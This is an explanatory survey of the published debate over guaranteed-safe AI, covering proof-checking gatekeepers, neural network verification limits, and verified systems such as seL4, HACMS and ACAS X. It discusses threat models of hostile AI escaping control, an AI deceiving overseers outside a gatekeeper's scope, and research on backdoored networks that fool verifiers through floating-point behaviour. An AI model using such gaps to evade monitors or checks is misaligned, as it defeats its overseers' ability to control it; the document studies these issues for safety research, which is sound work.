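# The debate over guaranteed-safe AI: published critiques and replies, 2023 to 2025

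## The two proposals and the debate that followed

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling powerful artificial intelligence by mathematical proof. Under these proposals, an AI system may act on the world only after a simple, trusted program has checked the system's proof that the action meets a written safety requirement. Developers today rely mostly on testing. They train a model, try it on many inputs, ask people to look for ways to make it misbehave, and patch the failures that turn up. These tests find real faults, but nobody can run them on every input and in every setting that a deployed system will meet, as Nora Ammann notes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Proof is appealing because it can cover cases nobody has tried.

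The debate grew out of two papers. *Provably safe systems*, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (September 2023), proposed that AI software and the hardware it runs on should be required to carry checkable proofs that they meet human requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (May 2024), broadened this into a framework covering several related strategies, which it named guaranteed safe AI. Critics responded in an essay, a talk and some long comment threads, and several proponents replied.

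### Formal verification in one small example

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a precisely described system has a precisely stated property. Suppose a short program takes a whole number x and returns x if x is zero or more, and −x otherwise. The property to prove is that the result is never negative. A tester might try 5, 0 and −3, get 5, 0 and 3, and feel fairly confident. A million more tests would increase that confidence but still leave almost all whole numbers untried.

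A proof needs two cases. If x is at least zero, the program returns x, which is not negative. If x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is above zero. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so the property holds for all of them, including those no one will ever enter.

The proof holds for the program as described, with whole numbers of any size. Many programs store a whole number in 32 binary digits, which gives a range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number in that range has no positive counterpart, and on most machines negating it gives the same negative number. Random testing would hit this input about once in 4.3 billion tries. Anyone who attempts the proof for the 32-bit program finds the problem immediately, because the second case fails, and then has to repair the program or rule that input out.

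Practitioners call the stated property a specification. They often write specifications and proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean that checks each step. Some also work on autoformalization, which means automatically translating ordinary text or code into statements that a proof assistant can check. A proof certificate is a proof written so that a small program can check it, so users don't have to trust whoever produced it.

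Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of candidate proofs to search grows exponentially with the length allowed. By contrast, a 300-line Python program can check proofs in MetaMath, a large library of formal mathematics, and its running time grows only in proportion to the proof's length. Both proposals depend on this asymmetry, because a very capable AI that nobody trusts can search for a proof, and a small program that people have good reason to trust can then check it.

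### The 2023 paper: proof-carrying AI on compliant hardware

Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro gives his affiliation as Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to break into computers at least as well as the best human hackers, and they assume that malicious people will control some of it. They consider training a model to behave better valuable but inadequate, partly because anyone can alter a model whose parameters are public. They want designs that remain safe even when the AI is hostile. They turn to mathematics because even a highly intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

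Their main building block is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis: software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Necula's original applications were modest ones such as type safety, which rules out certain elementary programming errors. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the technique to whole AI systems, and they break the work into four steps:

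1. discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task needs;
2. write the specification that the code must satisfy;
3. generate code that satisfies it;
4. generate a proof that the code does so.

They write that machine learning already outperforms people at the first step on many tasks, and that humans should keep doing the second with AI assistance. They regard the third and fourth steps as the hard ones and expect AI to take them over, citing automated theorem provers, which proved 56.5% of MetaMath's theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022.

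One consequence, which they call controversial, is that the deployed system would generally not be a neural network. Neural networks would help discover knowledge and write programs. Other AI tools would then extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code suited to proof.

The second building block is provably compliant hardware, because software proofs achieve little if someone can run other software. Such a chip would refuse to run any code that lacks a valid proof of compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the limits it places on software to the laws of physics. They extend the idea to drones, robots, factories and DNA synthesisers through what they call provable contracts, which are rules that secure hardware enforces by checking compliance before the device acts. Meta-contracts would govern how people may create or change these contracts, for example by setting a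 voting procedure. If sensors detected tampering, the chip would erase its cryptographic keys so that an attacker could not bypass the check by opening the device.

All this would need a global industry standard, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater. Tegmark and Omohundro compare it to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a drug, except that the hardware itself would enforce the standard. They would apply the standard first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

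Tegmark and Omohundro give a two-part argument for their paper's subtitle, which calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". The first part uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms, and the fact that even the largest computer has a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it. In the second part, they grant that a system might be safe even though nobody has written out the proof. People would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence about its safety, and an adversary can fake evidence but can't produce a valid proof of a false theorem.

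The paper calls the approach "likely the only way to avoid existential risk" in one place and says it "may be the only guaranteed solution" in another. The second claim is weaker, because someone could accept that only proof gives a guarantee and still think that methods without one would reduce the risk enough.

### The 2024 framework: world model, specification, verifier

David "davidad" Dalrymple was then running the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. He wrote the framework with sixteen co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and formal verification specialists such as Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett. Another co-author, Joar Skalse (2024), announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum on 17 May 2024 in a post of the same title.

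The framework has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks that an output or policy meets the specification relative to the world model, and issues a proof certificate that outsiders can audit.

Dalrymple and his co-authors say the world model should handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where the modeller can assign probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller can only give a range of possibilities. Ammann gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50, leaving the exact value open. She wants models to be sound overapproximations, which may allow behaviours that never occur but must include every behaviour that can.

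Developers can build each component more or less rigorously, and the framework ranks the options. Ammann places a proof of a sound bound high on the scale for verifiers, such as a proof that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C while it operates. This is a few levels above a computation that would reach a correct bound if it ran long enough but is not guaranteed to have done so yet.

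The two founding papers differ most in the guarantees they propose. Tegmark and Omohundro write about an AGI that provably never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons. Dalrymple and colleagues aim at "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which allows for a stated probability of failure. Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro, they don't claim that their approach is the only path. They say there may be other routes to such guarantees, such as extracting an interpretable policy from a trained network, and that experience will show which is easier in a given domain. One of the co-authors later quoted this passage in reply to critics.

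The proposals also differ in scale. The 2023 plan depends on worldwide hardware standards and extends to redesigning social institutions, while the framework describes an architecture that one developer could apply to one deployment. Ammann names passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as present or near-future uses.

This difference between the papers explains some of the later disagreement over whether proponents promise certainty. The critic Andrew Dickson took his example of an absolute promise from the 2023 paper. Agustin Martinez Suñe based his reply on the 2024 paper, in which the specification can include probabilities of harm.

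### One output on its way through the gatekeeper

In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro described the mechanism proposed in both papers as a gatekeeper between a complex AI system and its actions in the world. The AI may perform any computation, but it must submit a solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper, a simple trusted component, checks the proof and lets the solution take effect only if the check succeeds.

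To illustrate the sequence, suppose a water company wants an AI system to plan the pumping of a storage tank for the next ten hours at the lowest cost. The tank holds 60 cubic metres at the start. The company's engineers write a world model in which the inflow can be anywhere from 0 to 5 cubic metres an hour and the pump removes 5 cubic metres an hour when it runs. Their safety specification requires that the tank never hold more than 90 cubic metres.

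The AI system, which may be a huge neural network that nobody understands, receives the task, the model and the specification. It returns a plan to leave the pump off for six hours and then run it for four, along with a proof. The proof shows that in the worst case the tank gains 6 × 5 = 30 cubic metres during the first six hours and reaches 90. After that the pump removes at least as much as can flow in, so the level cannot rise further. The gatekeeper confirms that each step follows from the model and releases the plan to the pump's controller.

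If the AI had proposed waiting seven hours, the worst case would have been 95 cubic metres. No valid proof could then exist, and the gatekeeper would have blocked the plan no matter how persuasive the accompanying text was. The company would have kept using its old pumping rule. The gatekeeper would also block a safe plan if the AI failed to find a proof for it, so a refusal does not mean the plan was dangerous.

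If a storm sent 8 cubic metres an hour into the tank, the tank could overflow even though the proof was still valid, because the engineers left such an inflow out of their model. Proponents therefore add a runtime monitor, which watches the deployed system and switches it to a safer mode when observations depart from the model. Dalrymple and his co-authors also suggest limiting each approval to a fixed period. At the end of the ten hours, the system would shut down or fall back to a safe mode unless the AI had a newly verified plan. Tegmark and Omohundro would put the check in tamper-resistant hardware inside the pump, where neither the AI nor a dishonest employee could bypass it.

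### The texts and the people

People began discussing the 2023 paper within weeks on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the writing on AI safety. Commenters mainly asked how anyone would write down a requirement such as refusing to help terrorists, and Omohundro himself replied to several of them.

In August 2024 Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, who also co-wrote the framework, summarised their recent conversations in a post, *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024). The post treats the 2023 plan as one member of the larger guaranteed-safe family and lists fourteen projects that would advance it. These range from libraries of reusable specifications to a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick, which became the subject of a wager in the comments.

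Dickson's essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, appeared in the same month. Writing from the standpoint of a working engineer, he names five limitations that he thinks rule out strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. In October, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, then at the AI company Anthropic, gave a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He had attended the workshop that produced the draft of the framework, and he says he was offered co-authorship and declined. He has also said that he strongly supports the research as one part of a diverse portfolio but disagrees with many of the framework's central claims.

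Ammann, a co-author of the framework who works on the Safeguarded AI programme, called these two the most substantive critiques she knew of when she wrote her reply. The reply dates from early 2025, judging by comments that discuss R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January, and describe the framework as less than a year old. She speaks for herself, not for all seventeen authors. She argues that the approach deserves serious investment but does not claim that it is sure to succeed. Hatfield-Dodds responded briefly in the comments. Omohundro also commented, answering the talk there because, he explained, YouTube and LinkedIn would not accept a comment longer than a paragraph.

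The debate continued after that, but with fewer contributions. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a forum post from October 2025, links to Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list.

| Date | Text | Author | Role in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | *Provably safe systems* | Tegmark and Omohundro | First proposal |
| Autumn 2023 | LessWrong discussion of that paper | Various commenters, with replies by Omohundro | Early questions, mainly about specifications |
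| May 2024 | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | Dalrymple and colleagues | The wider framework |
| August 2024 | *Provably Safe AI* | Goldhaber and Omohundro | Outlook and fourteen projects |
| August 2024 | *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* | Dickson | Critical essay |
| October 2024 | *Formal Verification is Overrated* | Hatfield-Dodds | Critical talk |
| Early 2025 | *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* | Ammann | Reply to the essay, the talk and other objections |
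| October 2025 | *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* | A forum contributor | Later post on the same subject |

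## What is to be proved safe: the neural network or its outputs

A safety proof could be about a trained neural network, a program that does the same job, or a single plan that the network produces. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the Python testing library Hypothesis, first objects to proofs about the network. Even a very small language model has a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and he calls this "wildly larger than formal verification tools can usefully verify".

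The objection also concerns rounding. Computers store the parameters as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so arithmetic on them involves rounding. A proof may treat them as exact real numbers to make the mathematics easier. Hatfield-Dodds says its conclusions will then be "completely irrelevant", because the program that runs does not use real numbers.

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro had granted much of the first half of this argument when they wrote that the inner workings of language models look far too messy for easy formal verification. Both sides therefore doubt that anyone will prove a large language model safe by analysing its parameters. They disagree about whether it would be enough to prove something else safe, such as the model's outputs.

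### How verifiers bound a network's output

A neural network is a chain of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and usually passes the total through a simple function such as ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A verifier starts with a set of permitted inputs, such as every image whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a given photograph of a cat. It then tries to prove that the network labels every image in the set "cat". This property, called local robustness, is the one researchers study most.

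Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, records a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the rule for one layer. The rule calculates a neuron's lowest value from the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight, and its highest value from the opposite choices. The method is fast but ignores how the neurons depend on one another.

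Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1. Two neurons each compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first minus the second, so it is always 0. Interval arithmetic correctly bounds each neuron between 0 and 1. But it also allows for one neuron being 0 while the other is 1, so it bounds the output by [−1, 1]. This bound is sound, because the true value lies inside it, but it is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6, so a verifier using it can only return "unknown". A bound that is true but too loose to be useful is called vacuous.

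A better method, called CROWN, bounds each neuron by straight lines in x. On this range, ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2. The difference between the two neurons is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2, which is 1/2 for every x, and by the same argument at least −1/2. The new bound, [−1/2, 1/2], is half as wide and proves the property.

To prove that the output never exceeds 0.1, the verifier has to split the problem into two cases. When x is at least 0, both neurons return x and their difference is 0. When x is negative, both return 0, so the difference is again 0. This procedure, called branch and bound, will eventually settle any such question about a ReLU network, but each neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, the worst case is 2 to the power of 300, or about 10 to the power of 90. Good tools avoid most of these cases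 in practice, but no known method avoids the exponential growth in general, because the problem is NP-complete and nobody has found a fast general algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

A developer who wants to verify a large network therefore usually has to accept a method that sometimes returns "unknown", as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also notes. Depth makes this worse, because each layer starts from the loosened bounds of the one before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect when they divided networks between two graphics processors and used interval arithmetic for some of the intermediate steps. Every bound was still sound, but compared with CROWN on a single processor, the output bounds moved by 2.5 to 5.6 units in networks labelled as four layers deep and by at least 750 in a six-layer network.

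Memory is another constraint. The verifier must store the weights along with large tables of coefficients for its straight lines, and the standard tools keep all of this on one processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced the memory needed without loosening the bounds by storing the weights in pieces and assembling one layer at a time. Their method does not reduce the number of cases.

### The networks that verifiers handled in 2026

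The best public measure of neural network verification is an annual competition, whose latest results appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network listed there is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A listing means that tools could attempt the network, and the difficulty depends heavily on the question. Some of the 18 questions about this classifier let a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change.

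Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to bound because they contain more kinds of nonlinear function. The competition's dedicated transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Its designers reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. A language model with three billion parameters is about 40,000 times as large as the larger classifier. It may be possible to verify larger transformers than these, since Ladner and colleagues also cite a September 2026 preprint by Duong, Le and Nguyen on verifying large GPT models.

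The technology works well within its range. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Some of the networks have serious uses, including a group of 45 that advises aircraft how to turn when they might collide. Each of these has 300 neurons and five inputs. The original attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes for each question. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports faster proofs for image networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

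Experiments on small language models show that bounding a model's outputs gets harder as the model grows. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests an improved bounding method on artificial transformers of 1,200 to 265,000 parameters. The method's bounds were 99.2% tighter than those from interval arithmetic for the smallest transformer but 79.5% tighter for the largest, whose output interval was still 233 units wide. The paper also reports certifying at least 90% of 30 samples on BERT-tiny, a very small pretrained language model, for disturbances of 0.002.

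Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would stay correctly labelled if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 2/255. For another, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that strictly limiting how sharply a transformer's outputs respond to its inputs weakens the selective attention that makes transformers capable, and that the resulting guarantees are too weak to justify the loss.

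Language also makes it harder to say which inputs a proof should cover. A small range around one photograph is easy to define, but a chatbot receives arbitrary text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. In the worst case, a verifier that could only run the model and look at its answers would have to try them all. Practical verification would need inputs with structure that the proof can use, and ordinary conversation has little of it.

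Hatfield-Dodds's objection about network size holds for the property that matters here, safe behavior on every prompt. Verifiers can prove useful facts about networks with millions of parameters, but none of these results comes close to proving that property for a general-purpose language model.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The second half of the objection needs more qualification. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example of how floating-point arithmetic differs from exact arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 1. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, the answer is 0 because the format has too few digits to store 16,777,217. In double precision, the answer is 1. The order of operations can also change the result, and parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from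 one run to the next.

Most verifiers account for rounding errors in their own calculations, but the bounds they compute are for an ideal network that uses real numbers. Szász and colleagues prove that these bounds can fail to hold for the network as deployed. They then built networks with hidden backdoors that change the network's behaviour when they detect certain features of the machine, such as its precision or the order in which it adds numbers. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

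For an ordinary network with a comfortable margin, "completely irrelevant" is too strong. If a proof shows that "cat" beats every other label by a wide margin, rounding in the last few digits is unlikely to reverse the result. The competition had to deal with narrower margins in 2026, and its organisers now put a counterexample in a separate category if it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, because different software can give different results in such cases. But someone who can tamper with a network can exploit the gap deliberately, so the objection is stronger against Tegmark and Omohundro, who plan for hostile AI.

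Szász and colleagues mention one possible remedy, fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have known limits. A proof could also cover a program that uses only whole numbers, which the other route in the 2023 paper can produce.

### Extracting a program and proving that instead

Tegmark and Omohundro propose using neural networks to learn algorithms, then deploying those algorithms as ordinary code. Neural networks learn well because training can improve them through small, guided adjustments, while a direct search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, conventional software can run it just as efficiently, so replacing the network should not reduce performance.

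They describe two ways to get the code. A language model could write it directly, much as a physicist turns an intuition about falling objects into an equation. They worry that an AI able to convert all its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, in which case the method would come too late. Alternatively, a second AI could extract the code from the first one's parameters, an automated form of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks.

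Tegmark gave a small demonstration in a December 2023 talk called *Provably Safe AI*. He and Ziming Liu trained a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one step at a time, to add binary numbers. An automated tool then studied the network and produced Python code for the algorithm. They translated the code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

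Such a proof is possible because binary addition repeats one simple step. Working from right to left, it adds the two digits a and b at each position to a carry c, which is 0 or 1. It then writes a digit s and passes on a new carry c′, so that a + b + c = s + 2c′. A proof can show that after k positions, the number written so far plus 2^k times the carry equals the sum of the numbers formed by the last k digits of each input. This holds at the start, when the written number, the carry and the sum are all 0. The equation for a single position shows that if it holds after k positions, it also holds after k + 1. It therefore holds for numbers of any length.

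The proof is about the code that will run, so nothing has to be proved about the original network. If the tool extracts a faulty algorithm from the network, the proof will fail. The developers may have wasted their work, but an unsafe program cannot pass as long as the specification is correct.

Tegmark called this a toy example and promised a benchmark with a wider range of tasks. He was probably referring to *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored. Its system, MIPS, turns a recurrent network into a machine with a finite number of states and then searches for a Boolean or whole-number formula that reproduces it. MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not solve. GPT-4, which wrote programs for the same tasks, solved 30. A task counted as solved when a program was recovered, which is the step before proof.

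Addition also has a known algorithm and a specification one line long. A chatbot has neither. Tegmark suggested in the talk that most of a large model's parameters store facts, so researchers might separate a much smaller algorithmic part and prove things about that. Later work has reached larger models by giving up some of what the addition example achieved:

- *BlockCert* (2025) extracts components from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. It includes a theorem checked in Lean, but the error figures fed into the theorem come from measurements on a set of test prompts. The work explicitly disclaims a formal guarantee for all inputs.
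- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a mechanism for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. The verified mechanism is one that the researchers constructed and added, and the original model's own circuitry remains alongside it. The proof uses exact fractions and covers a declared set of inputs, and the researchers report a counterexample outside that set.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He is happy to use explicit software where it does match, but he expects that some tasks will still be done well only by learned systems, and that the risks of those systems will remain. The evidence so far favours him. Researchers have recovered complete programs for small algorithmic tasks, but nobody in this debate has pointed to a verified program that replaces a capable language model.

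### Leaving the network unproved

Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds about the weights, but replies that the framework requires only proofs about outputs, relative to the world model. In a comment under her post, Omohundro similarly concedes that verifying the network itself is unlikely to be practical for transformers, and he points to gatekeepers instead. He notes that researchers have verified properties of simpler networks and recommends a textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), which warns of mistakes caused by severe overapproximation.

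This answers the objection about size. In the water-tank example, proving that a ten-hour pumping plan cannot overflow the tank takes a few lines of arithmetic, even if the AI that wrote the plan has a trillion parameters. Rounding inside the network doesn't matter either, because the gatekeeper checks the finished plan, although the gatekeeper's own arithmetic still has to be right. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), work on large language models has similarly shifted towards certifying the software around a model, giving statistical guarantees over prompts, or enforcing rules on the model's actions while it runs.

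Relying on a gatekeeper narrows the guarantee to the outputs that pass through it. If the pump-planning AI can also send messages to the engineers, it could still deceive them despite the proof about the pump. A guarantee that an AI never lies must cover everything it might say, so enforcing it with a gatekeeper would require a formal test of honesty for each statement.

### Could anyone prove a brain safe?

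In the comments under Dickson's essay, one reader asked Omohundro whether he thought it possible to prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. The reader saw two enormous problems: defining which arrangements of atoms count as safe, and predicting what a complex set of neural networks will do.

Omohundro replied that his focus was on making infrastructure safe against AI attacks. He wanted software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that leaks no signals and social mechanisms that AI cannot manipulate. The commenter said this matched their reading of his paper with Tegmark, but that more recent writing had seemed to extend the goal to verifying the behaviour of AGI itself. They thought protected infrastructure might usefully supplement alignment, the effort to give AI systems the right goals.

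The 2023 paper partly supports that reading, since its plan already included both protecting infrastructure and checking actions. The paper says that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, and that even inscrutable AI systems can be required to supply proofs for the actions they recommend.

But the same paper's summary describes a world where "the only AGI that ever gets deployed consists of proof-carrying code", which does not fit an unverified neural network behind a gatekeeper. One could reconcile the two by treating the network as untrusted data inside a verified program, with a proof that nothing leaves the program except through the checker. That proof would establish containment, a much weaker guarantee than an AGI that provably never lies. Omohundro's answer therefore clarifies the 2023 proposal but also narrows it, and critics who took the paper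 to promise proofs about AGI itself had grounds in its text.

The commenter also raised a gap in the narrower aim, which is that an AI outside human control could build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet, where no gatekeeper would stop it. Omohundro agreed that this problem was potentially huge. His long-term designs require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that exists to be the most dangerous.

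## What formally verified systems have guaranteed so far

Some chips and programs already have formal proofs, and both sides of the debate use them as evidence. Dickson writes in his 2024 essay that nobody has a formal guarantee about how an engineered system will behave in the physical world. He argues that such guarantees would be so valuable that examples would come to mind at once if they were practical. Commenters offered an aircraft collision-avoidance system as a counterexample. Ammann cites a verified operating-system kernel and a military programme that used it. Each proof covers a particular description of a system, and these descriptions differ in how much of the working system they include.

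### A division circuit and the chip around it

One commenter on Dickson's essay said that chip engineers formally verify smaller parts of a design, then simulate the complete design on many random inputs to look for unusual failures. The commenter's example was a 2023 verification of a circuit that divides double-precision (64-bit) numbers. The engineers broke the problem into smaller pieces, and the proof took 7.5 hours of computer time.

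Trying all 2^128 combinations of two 64-bit inputs, at a billion a second, would take roughly 10^22 years.

The proof assumes that every wire carries a clean 0 or 1, and the commenter explicitly excluded electrical and thermal noise. Real chips can violate this assumption. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly accesses the same memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip, which no description in 0s and 1s would predict.

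Most of the disagreement in the thread was about whole chips. The commenter pointed to a diagram from Intel in which simulation is still used to check complete designs, and expected AI safety to depend on testing for the same reason. One reply attributed the reliance on simulation to the proof method. Chip verification mostly uses model checking, which explores the states a circuit can reach, and each extra bit of memory can double the number of those states. The reply argued that engineers must already have an argument in their heads for why the whole chip works, and that writing it out formally should make it only about four to ten times longer. Another reply noted that the 7.5 hours is needed only once, and that a hundred such proofs could run in parallel if each could use the others' guarantees as assumptions.

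That plan would work only if each proof's assumptions match what the neighbouring parts actually provide, and nobody in the thread named a complete modern processor verified this way. The commenter's description of current practice therefore still holds, although it doesn't show that the practice can't change.

### The seL4 kernel and the HACMS helicopter

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs. seL4 is a very small kernel of about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof, checked by the proof assistant Isabelle, that the C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel permits. The kernel therefore never crashes, and an attacker cannot exploit a buffer overflow in it. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops one program from altering or reading another's data without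 permission.

The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel took its authors about 20 person-years, including time spent building tools. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of assembly code were correct. Researchers later eliminated the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The proofs about reading data don't cover timing channels, through which a program can infer a secret from how long something takes. The proofs also cover only the kernel, so a program running on it may be full of bugs, but the guarantee is that those bugs cannot spread through the kernel into other programs.

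The American military research agency DARPA tested this separation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS, which began in 2012. Its teams rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. On the helicopter, seL4 separated the flight-critical software from less trusted programs. Professional attackers then received control of the compartment that ran the camera software but failed to break out of it or interfere with the flight.

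The attackers were tested for only a limited period, but the proof about the kernel explains why they failed. Nobody proved that the helicopter would stay in the air or avoid obstacles. HACMS is therefore good evidence for Omohundro's aim of protecting infrastructure against attack, and shows that the method can work on real vehicles. It doesn't refute Dickson, who accepts proofs about programs but doubts proofs about what happens in the world around them.

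### What Siemens's tool checked on Perseverance

Dickson's own example of success is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. He writes that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the lander's onboard software would not fail because of bugs. His source, Hupcey and Campbell's article *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars*, describes something narrower.

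Hupcey and Campbell's article is about terrain-relative navigation, which compared live camera images with stored images of the landing area and corrected the lander's course. Part of it ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. JPL's engineers used two Siemens tools to check that signals and resets passed safely between parts of the FPGA running on different clocks, and a third, PropCheck, to complement their simulations of the design. Hupcey and Campbell report no proof about the lander's software as a whole.

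Their claim that property checking makes a design "bug-free in all legal input scenarios" is true only of the properties that the engineers wrote down. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (2022), from JPL, separates verification, which establishes that software meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that it meets the user's needs. A property checker does only verification. Both authors worked on these tools at Siemens, and Siemens' *Pro Tip* (2022) gives the same account on the company's own site, so neither source is independent.

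JPL has also used formal methods on flight software, but mostly in forms more limited than full proof. Its engineers run model checkers on intricate subsystems to find deadlocks and race conditions, errors that depend on the timing of parallel tasks. Engineers working on flight software for storing files thought a full proof was infeasible under a mission's deadlines, so they combined model checking with testing.

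Dickson then writes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that programming and software faults account for about 20% of the total failure risk. If verification had removed every software fault, the failure rate would have dropped from about 50% to about 40%. The 20% figure comes from probes launched over six decades, so it may not apply to a recent lander. It also covers software faults, while the work that Hupcey and Campbell describe was largely about a chip. Dickson overstated what the engineers proved, but correcting this strengthens his conclusion, since even more of the mission's risk lay outside the proof.

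### The collision-avoidance system ACAS X

A commenter cited ACAS X as proof that formal verification of a physical system is already mature. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to tell pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The commenter pointed to a 2015 paper led by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and noted that the agency now deploys the system. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller account.

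ACAS X chooses its advice from a huge precomputed table of scores. Jeannin and colleagues judged the table too complex to verify directly, so they worked out a safe region for each kind of advice. A safe region is a set of positions and speeds from which following the advice prevents a near collision. They define a near collision as two aircraft being within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

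Suppose an aircraft is flying level and the system advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. In the simplest model the pilot responds immediately and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. If v is the current vertical speed, c the target speed and a the acceleration, the height gained after t seconds is

- vt + at²/2 until the aircraft reaches the target speed;
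- ct − (c − v)²/(2a) after that.

Here v is 0, so the aircraft reaches its target speed after about 3.1 seconds, and from then on it has gained 25t − 39 feet. It has climbed 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If another aircraft flying level at the first one's original height approaches at a closing speed of 800 feet a second, the advice is safe only if the two start more than about 4,950 feet apart (800 × 5.56, plus the 500-foot margin). A pilot who climbs harder or faster will be higher at every moment, so the proof also covers those responses. A five-second delay before the pilot reacts adds at least 4,000 feet to the required separation.

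Jeannin and colleagues proved the general version of this argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They also extended it to three dimensions, delayed responses and advice that the system can correct later. They assumed that

- both aircraft keep a constant horizontal speed and direction;
- the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed;
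- the pilot obeys within a stated delay and with at least a stated acceleration;
- only one other aircraft is involved.

They acknowledge that these assumptions weaken the overall guarantee.

They then compared the safe regions with the advice that version 13 of ACAS X gave, checking all 648 billion combinations stored in its table. This took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each. They call the comparison a test, "not a verification", because they checked only the stored points, and ACAS X also interpolates between them. The comparison also assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft were, while the real system relies on imprecise sensors.

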